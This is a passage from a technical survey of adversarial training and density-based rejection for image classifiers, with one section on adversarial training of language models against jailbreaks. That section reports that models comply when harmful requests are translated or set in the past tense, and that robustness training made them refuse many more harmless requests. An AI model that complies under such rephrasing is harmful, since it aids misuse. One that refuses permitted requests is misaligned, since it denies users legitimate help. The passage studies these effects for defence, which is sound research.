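HE avoids that cost. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding*, constrain the features during adversarial training, with little extra computation. In an ordinary network, a logit depends on the length of the feature vector as well as its direction. HE rescales the feature vector and each class's weight vector to length 1, so that the logit for class k depends only on the angle θ between them:

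$$z_k = s\cos\theta_k$$

The constant s sets the range of the logits. During training, HE also subtracts a margin m from the correct class's cosine. With s = 15 and m = 0.2, cosines of 0.8 for the correct class and 0.5 for its nearest rival give logits of 9 and 7.5 instead of 12 and 7.5. Making the feature vector longer has no effect, so the network has to turn it closer to the correct class to reduce the loss, and an attacker has to turn it too.

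This doesn't explain why HE gains 18 points under unseen attacks but almost nothing under the training attack, and Li and colleagues don't investigate it. Some of the gains may come from attacks missing errors that stronger attacks would find. The fast attack used throughout the benchmark slightly overestimated the MMA model's robustness to its training attack, so Li and colleagues used a stronger version for that model. They made no comparable check of the colour, displacement and perceptual attacks. An operator considering HE, MMA or AS should first test the model with several other attacks.

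### Treating attacks as domains

Another approach is to train on several attacks and hope that the robustness extends to others. Ibrahim, Guille-Escuret and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Out-of-Distribution Adversarial Robustness*, treat each attack as a separate domain, much as other researchers treat photographs and sketches. They borrow a method called risk extrapolation (REx), which adds the variance of the losses to their average:

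$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{A\in\mathcal{A}} L_A \;+\; \beta\,\mathrm{Var}_{A\in\mathcal{A}}(L_A)$$

Here L_A is the average loss under attack A. One network might have losses of 0.4, 0.8 and 1.8 under three attacks, and another 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. The first has a lower average loss (1.0 versus 1.1) but a higher variance (0.35 versus less than 0.01). With β = 1, the REx objective is lower for the second network, where an attacker gains little by choosing among the three attacks.

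Ibrahim and colleagues report that REx raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 16.9% to 23.5% against an ensemble of attacks, counting an image as correct only if the network withstood every attack. But in Li and colleagues' benchmark, a ResNet-18 trained with REx was less robust than one trained with plain l-infinity training. Its robust accuracy was 26.2% rather than 30.2% on shifted images, and 26.1% rather than 27.9% under unseen attacks.

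The two papers tested different versions of the method. The 23.5% comes from a network trained on the average loss over clean images and three attacks, with the REx penalty added. Li and colleagues added REx to multi-steepest descent (MSD), which takes the most damaging of three moves, one for each norm, at every step of the attack. Ibrahim and colleagues tested both versions, and their results, in percent, explain much of the disagreement.

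| CIFAR-10 test | Plain l-infinity training | Average + REx | MSD + REx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst of all attacks | 16.9 | 23.5 | 19.6 |
| Worst of the attacks that no network trained on | 28.9 | 27.9 | 30.3 |
| Carlini-Wagner l2 attack | 17.4 | 29.6 | 20.9 |
| AutoAttack, l-infinity | 44.8 | 43.1 | 44.8 |
| StAdv (displaced pixels) | 12.1 | 31.8 | 22.7 |
| Corrupted images, no attack | 52.3 | 48.2 | 51.2 |

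Accuracy against an ensemble can't exceed accuracy against its strongest member, which for plain training was the Carlini-Wagner attack. The 16.9% therefore almost entirely reflects accuracy against that one attack, and the network that reached 23.5% had trained on it. On attacks that none of the networks had trained on, that network's accuracy was one point lower than plain training's. The improvement against StAdv is better evidence of transfer, because none of these networks had trained on displaced pixels.

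The scoring also differs. OODRobustBench averages accuracy over its unseen attacks. REx is designed to give up accuracy against weak attacks to gain it against the strongest, so it can score lower than other methods on that average but higher on the ensemble.

Finally, Li and colleagues had a stronger baseline. Their plainly trained network reached 49.4% in-distribution, compared with 44.8% for Ibrahim and colleagues', while the REx networks were closer, at 43.3% and 44.8% respectively. For a network at 43.3%, the trend line predicts about 25.6% on shifted images, slightly below the 26.2% that Li and colleagues measured. Their REx network therefore seems to start with lower robustness and then lose about as much under shift as the trend predicts.

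The ensemble is the better measure when an attacker can try several methods and keep whichever works. Neither paper gives a reason to use REx across attacks when the images are shifted. Li and colleagues suggest treating groups of images as the domains instead.

In *Generalist++*, Wang and colleagues instead train up to three copies of a network, with separate copies for clean images, l-infinity attacks and l2 attacks, and combine the copies' weights into a shared network. Later in training, each copy periodically restarts from the shared weights. The result is a single network that takes no more compute to run than an ordinary one, but the trainer still has to choose the norms in advance.

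### Adding attacks as they appear

A trainer can also update the model when a new attack appears. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) started with a WideResNet-28-10 trained on CIFAR-10 against l2 attacks. They then added StAdv, l-infinity attacks and the colour attack ReColor one at a time, with ten passes through the training data for each.

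Updating the network on the new attack alone makes it less robust to earlier ones. Training on StAdv lowered accuracy under the l2 attack from 69.7% to 45.5%. The next update, on l-infinity attacks, lowered accuracy under StAdv from 54.5% to 11.2%.

Their remedy, which is closely related to VR, penalises the largest distance between the logits of the clean image and those of any attacked version. The logits of any two points in the ball are at most twice that distance apart, so the two penalties never differ by more than a factor of two. With the penalty, the same two drops were from 69.8% to 62.2% and from 61.5% to 47.3%.

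The best results also required some training on old attacks. In the version below, the trainer picks one known attack for each batch of images, favoring those that currently cause the most errors. The table compares this version with training from scratch on all four attacks.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Average over four attacks | Worst of four attacks | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, worst attack per image | 84.3% | 54.2% | 37.4% | 61 |
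| From scratch, average over attacks | 87.8% | 54.5% | 30.4% | 52 |
| From scratch, random attack per batch | 86.3% | 54.3% | 30.8% | 13 |
| Continual training with penalty | 87.6% | 58.9% | 34.9% | 27 |

Continual training took longer in total than training from scratch with random attacks, because the penalty roughly doubled the initial stage to 17 hours. But each later update took only about three hours, which shortens the time a newly published attack remains usable. Training from scratch gave better results on CIFAR-100 and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Even on CIFAR-10, an attacker who can choose among the four attacks succeeds on about two-thirds of images.

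### Sampling the inputs that the training set missed

Language models have a similar gap. Adversarial training can teach a model to refuse harmful requests despite optimised attacks, yet the model may comply when someone translates the request or puts it in the past tense. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues attribute this to fixed training sets that contain too few of the ways people can phrase a request (*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, 2026).

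Distributional adversarial training (DAT) replaces the fixed prompts with samples from a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text before a passage as well as after it. Given the opening of each harmful answer, this model generated 1,000 prompts that might lead to it. The trainers kept the 16 that worked best on the model they wanted to protect, which gave 1,600 prompts across all the answers. They then searched for the most damaging small changes to each prompt's numerical representation, much as PGD does with pixels, and trained the model to refuse despite them. Another term in the training loss kept the model's behaviour on ordinary conversations close to the original.

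The next table gives the share of 100 harmful behaviours that attackers could elicit. "Inpainting" attacks use prompts from a diffusion model, and the "any attack" column counts a behaviour if at least one of five attacks succeeded. The last column is the share of harmless but risky-sounding requests that the model answered.

| Model and training | Inpainting | Any attack | Harmless requests answered |
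|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, original | 98% | 100% | 66% |
| Llama3-8B, adversarial training on fixed prompts | 88% | 88% | 46% |
| Llama3-8B, DAT | 32% | 36% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, original | 99% | 100% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, adversarial training on fixed prompts | 92% | 93% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, DAT | 14% | 18% | 46% |

The reduction is large, but most of it is against inpainting, an attack that generates prompts the same way DAT generates its training data. Against the other four attacks, training Llama3-8B on fixed prompts already kept success rates to 13% or less, and DAT's rates were similar. The main tests also omit translated and past-tense prompts, even though failures on these motivated the method. The tests therefore show that DAT improves robustness on the distribution it samples from, but not how much it helps on other inputs.

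Hu and colleagues prove that the risk under the sampled prompts differs from the true risk by at most 2Mε, where M bounds the loss and ε is the average distance between the real distribution of prompts and the diffusion model's. They don't measure ε, and if the loss lies between 0 and 1, the bound is uninformative once ε reaches one half.

Both kinds of adversarial training also made the models refuse many more harmless requests. On Llama3-8B, the increase was the same with fixed and sampled prompts, so sampling did not cause it.

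### When to refuse

The system should reject every out-of-class image, because no label is correct. Training on outliers helps the system do this by teaching the model to recognise such images.

For a shifted or attacked image of a known class, the choice depends on costs. Let p be the probability that the model's label is right, C_w the cost of a wrong label and C_r the cost of a refusal. Answering has an expected cost of (1 − p)C_w, so refusing is cheaper when

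$$p < 1 - \frac{C_r}{C_w}$$

If a wrong label is ten times as harmful as a refusal, the system should answer only when it is at least 90% likely to be right. BDM should then label ordinary, unattacked CIFAR-10 images, where its accuracy is 93.2%, and refuse shifted ones, where its accuracy is 76.0%. If a wrong label is only twice as harmful, the threshold is 50%, and BDM should label shifted images too. Its accuracy falls to 44.4% on shifted images that have been attacked, so it should refuse shifted images if attackers have altered more than about four in five of them. In a moving car, where a refusal may be nearly as harmful as an error, the threshold is close to zero and the effort should go into training.

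These are averages over groups of images. A detector that could identify the individual images the model gets wrong would let the system refuse fewer images.

Retraining is much more attractive when the trainer has examples of the new inputs. If the problem is a known attack, the trainer can add that attack to training. Dai and colleagues did this and raised accuracy under StAdv from 2% to more than 50% with a few hours of training. If the problem is a new camera or hospital, the trainer can use labelled images from it in adversarial training and hold some back to measure p under attack. If the images are unlabelled, the trainer can still estimate p roughly from the agreement between models.

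Without any examples of the shifted inputs, the operator can't measure p or train for the shift. Extra data and a better architecture still help, but they recover only part of the lost robustness. In that case, if errors do much more harm than refusals, the system should refuse inputs that look unlike the training data until someone has collected and labelled enough of them to retrain the model.

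## Rejecting inputs by density in the penultimate layer

Density-based rejection uses the classifier's own features to recognise unfamiliar inputs. Each clean training image has a feature vector in the penultimate layer, and the vectors of one class usually form a cluster. If a new image's vector falls where clean training vectors are rare, the system refuses to label it. The operator needs no examples of attacks or out-of-class images and doesn't have to retrain the network.

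### The procedure

The operator starts with a trained classifier, its training images and some clean images held back from training.

1. Run the clean training images through the network and store each feature vector h(x) under its class label.
2. Fit a density model p(h | c) to the vectors of each class c.
3. For a new image, compute h(x) and its density under the predicted class, or under whichever class gives the highest density.
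4. Compute the same score for the held-out clean images and choose a threshold that most of them pass, commonly 95%.
5. Refuse the new image if its density is below the threshold. Otherwise, return the classifier's label.

Softmax probabilities always add up to 100%, but the densities can be low for all ten classes at once.

### Kernel density

One way to estimate a density is to place a small bump on every training vector and average the bumps. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, used this method on the last hidden layer. For an image with predicted class t, the score is, up to a constant factor,

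$$\hat K(x,t)=\frac{1}{n_t}\sum_{x_i\in X_t}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert h(x)-h(x_i)\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

where X_t is the set of n_t training images of class t. The bandwidth σ sets the width of the bumps.

For example, a class might have three training vectors with one feature each: 0, 1 and 2. With a bandwidth of 1, a new value of 0.5 scores 0.55 and a value of 4 scores 0.006, so a threshold can separate them. With a bandwidth of 0.1, the value 0.5 scores about 10⁻¹¹, even though it lies between two training points. With a bandwidth of 10, the value 4 scores 0.91, nearly as high as the 0.99 for 0.5. The usual remedy is to pick the bandwidth that makes the training data most likely, leaving each point out of its own estimate because including it would always favor the narrowest bandwidth.

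Feinman and colleagues attacked images that their networks had classified correctly and checked how often the density fell below that of the original image.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM (one full-sized gradient step) | 95.6% | 70.1% |
| BIM (many small steps), stopped at the first error | 98.0% | 76.4% |
| BIM, continued well past the first error | 90.5% | 98.8% |
| JSMA (changes a few pixels) | 98.5% | 91.5% |
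| Carlini-Wagner | 98.4% | 92.4% |

These are not detection rates, because a detector does not have access to the original image and must compare the attacked image with other clean images, whose densities vary widely.

The full detector in the paper combined the density with a second score, the variation in the network's output when random units are switched off. A logistic regression trained on attacked images weighted the two scores. The detector reached an AUROC of 0.93 on MNIST and 0.86 on CIFAR-10, counting both clean and randomly perturbed images as legitimate.

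Weights learned this way can fail on other attacks. Lee and colleagues trained a similar combination of kernel density and softmax confidence on FGSM images alone. Against BIM on a CIFAR-10 DenseNet, the detector's AUROC was 0.03, meaning it almost always scored an attacked image as more ordinary than a clean one. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) reports that the density score itself missed Carlini-Wagner attacks on CIFAR, and also on MNIST once the attacker took the score into account.

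### One Gaussian per class

Lee and colleagues replaced the bumps with a single Gaussian per class. Each class has its own mean, and all classes share one covariance matrix:

$$\mu_c=\frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}h(x_i),\qquad \Sigma=\frac1N\sum_c\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}(h(x_i)-\mu_c)(h(x_i)-\mu_c)^\top$$

The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean:

$$d^2(x)=\min_c\,(h(x)-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h(x)-\mu_c)$$

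A larger distance means a lower density. The inverse covariance divides each deviation by the variance in its direction, so a one-unit deviation adds more to the distance in a direction where the training vectors barely vary.

The shared covariance connects this model to the softmax classifier. Multiplying out the square gives

$$\log p(h\mid c)=\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}h-\tfrac12\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c-\tfrac12h^\top\Sigma^{-1}h+\text{constant}$$

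The first two terms form a linear score for class c, like a logit. The third is the same for every class, so it cancels in the softmax. If the classes are Gaussian with equal covariances, the probability of each class given the features therefore has the same form as the output of a softmax layer. Lee and colleagues found that labelling images by the nearest mean was about as accurate as using softmax.

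This doesn't show that the features are Gaussian. The third term lowers the density of remote vectors under every class but doesn't affect the label. The detector therefore relies partly on a quantity that the classifier was not directly trained to make informative.

The next table gives results for a CIFAR-10 ResNet with SVHN house numbers as the out-of-class images.

| Score | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
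| Highest softmax probability | 67.5% | 0.90 |
| ODIN | 13.5% | 0.97 |
| Mahalanobis, final features only | 45.5% | 0.94 |
| Mahalanobis, final features, adjusted input | 7.7% | 0.98 |
| Mahalanobis, features from all blocks | 8.6% | 0.98 |
| Mahalanobis, both additions | 3.6% | 0.99 |

The adjustment, much like ODIN's, moves each image slightly towards its nearest class before the detector scores it. On its own, the distance in the penultimate layer failed to reject almost half of the house-number images, so the two additions account for most of the method's reputation.

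Lee and colleagues tuned these additions on 1,000 clean images and 1,000 images of house numbers. When they tuned on FGSM images instead, the full method's FPR95 rose from 3.6% to 24.2%. An operator who doesn't know what kinds of inputs will arrive should expect a rate closer to 24.2%.

### Gaussian mixtures

A single Gaussian describes a class poorly if the class's vectors form several groups. Suppose half the values of one feature lie around −3 and half around +3, each group with a variance of 1. The fitted Gaussian has a mean of 0 and a variance of 10, so its density is highest at 0, although hardly any training vectors have values near 0. A mixture of two Gaussians has a density about 45 times lower at 0 than at 3.

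A mixture with J components for class c has the density

$$p(h\mid c)=\sum_{j=1}^{J}\pi_{cj}\,\mathcal N(h;\mu_{cj},\Sigma_{cj})$$

where the weights π_cj add up to 1. No formula gives the best parameters directly, so the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm improves a first guess by alternating two steps. In the expectation step, it computes how much of each training vector h_i to assign to each component:

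$$r_{ij}=\frac{\pi_{cj}\,\mathcal N(h_i;\mu_{cj},\Sigma_{cj})}{\sum_k\pi_{ck}\,\mathcal N(h_i;\mu_{ck},\Sigma_{ck})}$$

The maximisation step recomputes each component's weight, mean and covariance as averages over the training vectors, weighted by r_ij. A vector with r = 0.9 for the first component and 0.1 for the second counts nine times as much towards the first mean as towards the second.

A round of EM never lowers the likelihood of the training vectors, but the final result depends on the starting guess. A component can also shrink onto a single vector, where its density grows without limit. Adding a small constant to the diagonal of every covariance matrix prevents this. Some methods, such as AROS, use a density fitted to features to generate artificial outliers for training.

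### Setting the threshold

If the features of a class were exactly Gaussian with a known mean and covariance, the operator could calculate the threshold, because the squared Mahalanobis distance would follow a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per feature. With two features, 5% of legitimate inputs would have a squared distance above −2 ln 0.05, or about 5.99.

Suppose a class has its mean at the origin, a variance of 1 for each feature and no correlation between features. An input at (3, 1) has a squared distance of 9 + 1 = 10, so the system rejects it. An input at (2, 1) has a squared distance of 5 and passes. If the first feature had a variance of 4, the input at (3, 1) would have a squared distance of 9/4 + 1 = 3.25 and would also pass.

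With hundreds of features, estimation error makes this calculation unreliable. The squared distances of N training vectors from their own mean, scaled by their own covariance, average exactly D, the number of features. For new images from the same Gaussian class, the average is about DN/(N − D). With 512 features and 1,000 training images, this average is about 1,050 instead of 512. The chi-squared threshold for 512 features is about 566, so using it would reject almost every legitimate image. Pooling 50,000 images to estimate a shared covariance reduces the average for new images to about 517.

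Held-out images avoid the problem because their scores contain the same estimation error as those of future inputs. The operator sorts the distances of 1,000 held-out images and sets the threshold at the 950th smallest. The false rejection rate then has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points around the intended 5%. If each of ten classes gets its own threshold from 100 images, the standard error rises to 2.2 points. A single threshold is more stable, but it rejects more images from classes whose features spread widely.

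The rejection rate also depends on which held-out images are used to set the threshold. *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues, 2025) sets the threshold to keep 95% of the clean images that the network classified correctly. Misclassified images tend to have unusual features, so this rule probably rejects more than 5% of all clean images. If the operator wants the system to label foggy images, the held-out set should include some.

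### Why a large shift can disappear among 512 features

In high dimensions, the detector can miss a large change in a single direction. With 512 independent features of unit variance, the squared distances of legitimate images average 512 with a standard deviation of √(2 × 512) = 32. Shifting an input by three standard deviations in one direction raises its squared distance by only 9 on average. The next table gives the approximate chance that a detector with a 5% false rejection rate rejects such an input.

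| Number of features in the score | Chance of refusal |
|---|---|
| 1 (the shifted direction) | 85% |
| 2 | 77% |
| 10 | 49% |
| 512 | 9% |

With 512 features, a shift in a single direction would have to reach about 7.3 standard deviations before the detector rejected half of such inputs. A shift of only 0.33 standard deviations in every direction would have the same effect, because the 512 small contributions add up in the squared distance. The detector can therefore miss a large change in one feature while catching much smaller changes spread over many.

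Kernel density has a related difficulty. Two independent vectors from this class have an average squared distance of 1,024, with a standard deviation of 64. With a bandwidth of 1, a training vector at a squared distance of 960 contributes e⁶⁴ times as much as one at 1,024, so the nearest training vector practically determines the score.

### A combined system for retinal scans

*Defending against adversarial attacks on medical imaging AI system, classification or detection?* (Li, Pan and Zhu, 2020) combines adversarial training with density-based rejection for optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans of the retina. The classifier is trained to label mildly attacked images correctly, and the density model rejects images whose features fall outside the clusters formed by clean images.

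The public dataset contains 84,495 scans from 4,686 patients in four classes: choroidal neovascularisation, diabetic macular oedema, drusen and normal. Li, Pan and Zhu drew 4,000 scans for training, 1,000 for testing and 1,000 to use without labels, with equal numbers from each class. They sampled scans rather than patients, so scans from the same patient could appear in both the training and test sets, which would make the task easier.

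The classifier was a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. Half the images in each training batch were clean, and the other half were FGSM adversarial examples with l-infinity budgets between 0.001 and 0.003 on the 0 to 1 scale. The network also assigned provisional labels to the unlabelled scans and trained on attacked versions of them, with five times the weight in the loss.

To build the detector, Li, Pan and Zhu took the penultimate features of the 4,000 clean training scans and used EM to fit a Gaussian mixture to each class, adding a small constant to the diagonals of the covariance matrices. Each class has about 1,000 training vectors, but a full covariance matrix for 512 features has 131,328 distinct entries. If the mixture has two or more components, some may get fewer than 512 vectors, and without the constant their covariance matrices would have no inverse.

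The attacker knew the classifier's architecture and weights and used ten-step PGD with a budget of 0.005 or 0.01. Both budgets are larger than those used in training, although 0.01 is only 2.6 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale. The attacker tried to change the label without accounting for the density model, and the paper reports no attacks that targeted both the classifier and the density model.

The table counts errors over 1,000 clean scans and their 1,000 attacked versions. Wrong labels and refusals of clean scans count as errors, but refusals of attacked scans do not. Guided complement entropy is a training loss that pushes the classes further apart without using attacks.

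| Training | PGD budget | Robust accuracy | Errors without detector | Errors with detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.005 | 11.5% | 965 | 892 |
| Guided complement entropy | 0.005 | 0.3% | 1,057 | 713 |
| Adversarial, labelled scans only | 0.005 | 42.0% | 647 | 634 |
| Adversarial, with unlabelled scans | 0.005 | 86.4% | 223 | 215 |
| Adversarial, with unlabelled scans | 0.01 | 17.5% | 912 | 450 |

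Against the weaker attack, the detector reduced the full system's errors only from 223 to 215. The 223 errors without the detector were 136 successful attacks and 87 clean scans that the classifier mislabelled. Those 87 count as errors whether the detector accepts or refuses them, so the other 128 of the 215 errors must be attacks that the detector missed and correctly classified scans that it refused. If it stopped 100 of the 136 attacks, for example, it also refused 92 correctly classified scans.

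The detector was much more useful against the stronger attack, removing 462 errors at a budget where the classifier failed on 825 of 1,000 attacked scans. If the threshold was the same in both tests, the detector refused at most 128 good scans, so it stopped between 56% and 72% of the successful attacks. This supports the intended division of work, but the detector still missed more than a quarter of those attacks.

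Li, Pan and Zhu conclude that the detector filters out the vast majority of these attacks, citing an average precision of 0.973 at the weaker budget. Average precision is the area under the precision-recall curve. It depends on which inputs count as positive, and the paper doesn't specify this. With 136 attacks and 1,000 clean scans, random guessing would score 0.12 if attacks were the positives and 0.88 if clean scans were. The number of successful attacks also differs between training methods, so the higher score with adversarial training (0.973, against 0.852 with ordinary training) doesn't prove that robust features make attacks easier to detect.

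The error count treats a refused scan the same as a wrong diagnosis. A clinic that sends refused scans to a doctor would give refusals less weight, which favours the detector. But the count also assumes that attacked scans are as common as clean ones. If attacks were rare, most refusals would be mistakes.

The comparisons vary the training method and whether a detector is used, but not the layer or the density model. The paper doesn't report the number of mixture components or the threshold, and it doesn't test whether a mixture beats a single Gaussian. Every scan showed one of the four known conditions, so the results cover unseen attacks but not other diseases or a new scanner.

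### Choosing the layer

The penultimate layer is convenient, but earlier layers often hold information that the classifier has discarded by then. Capelli and colleagues tested several detectors against BIM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool attacks on two CIFAR-100 classifiers, the convolutional network VGG16 and the transformer ViT-B/16. The table gives the AUROC.

| Detector | VGG16, four attacks | ViT-B/16, four attacks | ViT-B/16, Places365 scenes | ViT-B/16, SVHN |
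|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, layer before the logits | 0.42–0.57 | 0.74–0.87 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Mahalanobis, many layers, weights learned from other outliers | 0.54–0.90 | 0.57–0.98 | 0.03 | 0.51 |
| Mixtures on many layers | 0.78–0.93 | 0.85–0.95 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

On VGG16, the single-layer distance performed close to chance. Using more layers helped against most attacks but requires a rule for combining their scores. The Mahalanobis version learns this rule from example outliers. When those examples were images of house numbers, its AUROC on outdoor and indoor scenes was 0.03, compared with 0.97 for the single-layer distance, which uses no example outliers.

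Capelli and colleagues propose the method in the last row, which avoids learning from outliers. They compress each layer's input to a short vector, fit a mixture to these vectors and record which class labels tend to go with each component. For a new image, each layer gives an estimate of the class. The score measures how closely the pattern of estimates matches the typical pattern for the predicted class. An attack that changes the final label but not the earlier layers' estimates would get a low score.

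An operator who has no example outliers is safer using the single layer or this mixture method than a learned combination. None of these attacks was designed to evade the detector.

### Components, shrinkage and dimension reduction

Capelli and colleagues also choose the number of mixture components without using outliers. They pick the combination of component count and compressed vector length that most often puts the true class in the layer's top three. Another option is to maximise the likelihood of held-out clean features, but a better fit to clean data doesn't guarantee better detection. One component per class is a sensible starting point, especially when a class has few images.

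Covariance shrinkage makes the estimated matrix more stable by mixing it with a simple one:

$$\Sigma_s=(1-s)\,\Sigma+s\,\tau I$$

Here I is the identity matrix, τ is the average variance, and s lies between 0 and 1. Without shrinkage, small fluctuations in nearly constant features can dominate the score. Suppose two features have variances of 100 and 0.01. A deviation of 1 in the second feature adds 100 to the squared distance. With s = 0.1, that feature's variance becomes about 5, and the same deviation adds only 0.2.

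Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, gradually shrank the covariance of ImageNet features from a ResNet-50 from the fitted matrix to the identity. The likelihood of the clean features fell, but detection steadily improved. With the identity matrix, the Mahalanobis distance is the Euclidean distance to the class mean. Lee and colleagues, however, had found that the Mahalanobis distance worked better than the Euclidean distance on a CIFAR-10 ResNet, so the amount of shrinkage has to be tested on each network.

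Dimension reduction drops some directions altogether. Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps only the directions in which the training features vary most. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared 22 scores and found that PCA improved the Mahalanobis distance on convolutional networks in 50 of 64 comparisons, though not enough to put it among the best scores. PCA can also remove the direction in which an unfamiliar image differs from the training data.

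Another change that takes little computation is to scale every feature vector to length 1 before fitting the Gaussians. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that this improved the Mahalanobis distance in 93% of their tests on the convolutional network VGG-13 and 61% of those on vision transformers. On ImageNet models, the scaled version was the best score in 34% of tests, compared with 6% for the original.

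### Standard or robust features

Adversarial training changes the features on which the density depends. The RobustBench paper had already reported that l-infinity training worsens OOD detection. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) measured the effect on unattacked test images at several training budgets in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, a study of 56 ImageNet ResNet-50 networks and 21 detectors.

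| l-infinity training budget | Clean accuracy | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.9% | 0.89 |
| 0.5/255 | 73.8% | 0.87 |
| 1/255 | 72.1% | 0.86 |
| 2/255 | 69.1% | 0.83 |
| 4/255 | 63.9% | 0.80 |
| 8/255 | 54.6% | 0.71 |

Adversarial training with a small perturbation budget lowers the AUROC only slightly, but at 8/255 the AUROC is 18 points lower than without adversarial training. These figures are averages over many kinds of detector. Krumpl and colleagues found a larger drop for scores based on softmax confidence than for scores based on distances between features, which is a reason to prefer feature-based scores when the classifier is robust. They note that adversarial training compresses the differences between logits. It may also make the network ignore fine detail that would reveal an unfamiliar object.

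Robust networks have the advantage when an attacker can alter the out-of-class images, as the earlier tests with the GEN score suggested. An operator could fit the density to the features of a second, ordinary network and keep the robust one for labels. This would probably detect more unaltered outliers, but an attacker could move the ordinary network's features a long way with small changes to the pixels. Ordinary features are therefore the better choice unless attacks are likely.

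Other training choices also affect detection. Krumpl and colleagues found that among networks at least as accurate as the standard ResNet-50, detection got slightly worse as accuracy rose. Training methods that blend images, such as MixUp and CutMix, compressed the features and increased the overlap between familiar and unfamiliar images. The match between network and detector explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, more than either factor alone. A detector's published score on an ordinary network is therefore weak evidence of how well it will work on a robust one.

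### Whether feature density answers the right question

Li, Lu and colleagues argue that no adjustment of this kind can solve the basic problem. A feature detector tests whether an input's features are far from those of the training data, not whether the input came from another distribution. They describe two ways the results of these two tests differ.

The first is that the network may never have learned features that distinguish unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The task doesn't require telling cats from dogs, and their features overlapped almost completely. Detecting the dogs by Mahalanobis distance gave an AUROC of 0.54, barely better than guessing. To estimate the best any feature detector could do, they also trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and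 unfamiliar images. Even with features from a very large transformer pretrained on internet-scale data, this classifier fell more than 5 points short of a perfect AUROC on a difficult set of unfamiliar ImageNet-like images.

The second is that irrelevant features can obscure useful ones, as in the 512-feature example. Choosing PCA directions using the actual outliers raised the Mahalanobis distance's AUROC by more than 10 points on average across four ImageNet networks. But the 32 best directions for one set of outliers made detection worse on others, so an operator can't choose them without knowing which outliers will arrive.

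A better density model wouldn't remove this difficulty, because the ideal score also depends on the OOD density, which the operator doesn't know. Li, Lu and colleagues illustrate this with ID values centred at 0 and OOD values centred at 2, both with a variance of 1. A perfect model of the ID density gives more unusual scores to values farther from 0 in either direction, and its AUROC is 0.86. A rule that scores larger values as more unusual reaches 0.92, but only someone who knows where the OOD values lie would choose it.

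The argument is strongest for out-of-class images. With an attacked image of a known class, however, the attacker must move the feature vector across a boundary between classes to change the label, because the logits depend only on the features. The vector can still land in a dense part of the wrong class, where a density detector would accept it. Results from the retinal system suggest that a simple attack doesn't usually move it that far, since the detector stopped more than half of the successful attacks at the larger budget.

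Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that, on convolutional networks, scores based on feature geometry did well on outliers far from the training classes, while scores based on logits did better on outliers close to them. Feature detectors may therefore be adequate for rejecting an image of a road sign given to a medical system, but not for rejecting an unfamiliar disease that resembles a known one.

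Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also tried to use eight measurements of a network's training features, without any outliers, to predict which detectors would suit it. They fitted the predictor on VGG-13 networks, used it to shortlist detectors for ResNet-18 networks, and measured how far the best detector on the shortlist fell short of the best one available. Compared with always using the strongest single detector, the shortfall was 55% smaller for close outliers and 80% smaller for distant ones. Part of that advantage comes from counting only the best of about eight shortlisted detectors, and the operator would still have to choose one. On ImageNet models and fine-tuned transformers, the predicted shortlist did about as well as a random one of the same size.

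## Training classifiers and detectors on perturbed outliers

Density-based rejection uses a classifier's features without further training, so it can miss an unfamiliar image that the network never learned to distinguish from a familiar one. Other methods train the network to reject unfamiliar images. Some use only the original training images, while others add out-of-class images, called outliers, and usually train on adversarially perturbed versions of them too.

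### Labels that fade with distance

Ordinary adversarial training teaches a network to be highly confident in the correct class throughout the perturbation ball. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2020), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, suggest that this is why robustness ends at the edge of the ball. High confidence in one class can't continue in every direction, because it would eventually reach regions that belong to other classes, but equal confidence in all classes can. If a network learns to become unsure towards the edge of the ball, it may stay unsure beyond it, and the system can then reject unfamiliar attacks because the network's confidence is low.

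Their method, CCAT, therefore changes the label that the network learns for an attacked image. The new label mixes the correct one with equal probabilities for all K classes:

$$\tilde y=\lambda\,\mathrm{onehot}(y)+(1-\lambda)\frac{1}{K},\qquad \lambda=\Big(1-\min\big(1,\tfrac{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty}{\varepsilon}\big)\Big)^{\rho}$$

The one-hot label gives the correct class a probability of 1 and every other class 0. The exponent ρ, which Stutz and colleagues set to 10, controls how fast the label moves toward a uniform distribution as the perturbation grows. If an attacker perturbs an image of a frog by a tenth of the budget, λ is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, and the new label is 41% frog and 6.5% for each of the other nine classes. At half the budget, frog gets 10.1%, and at the full budget, every class gets 10%.

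Half of each training batch consists of clean images with their ordinary labels, so the network still learns to classify. The training attack raises the highest probability of any wrong class, rather than lowering the probability of the correct class, because a wrong label does harm only if its confidence passes the rejection threshold.

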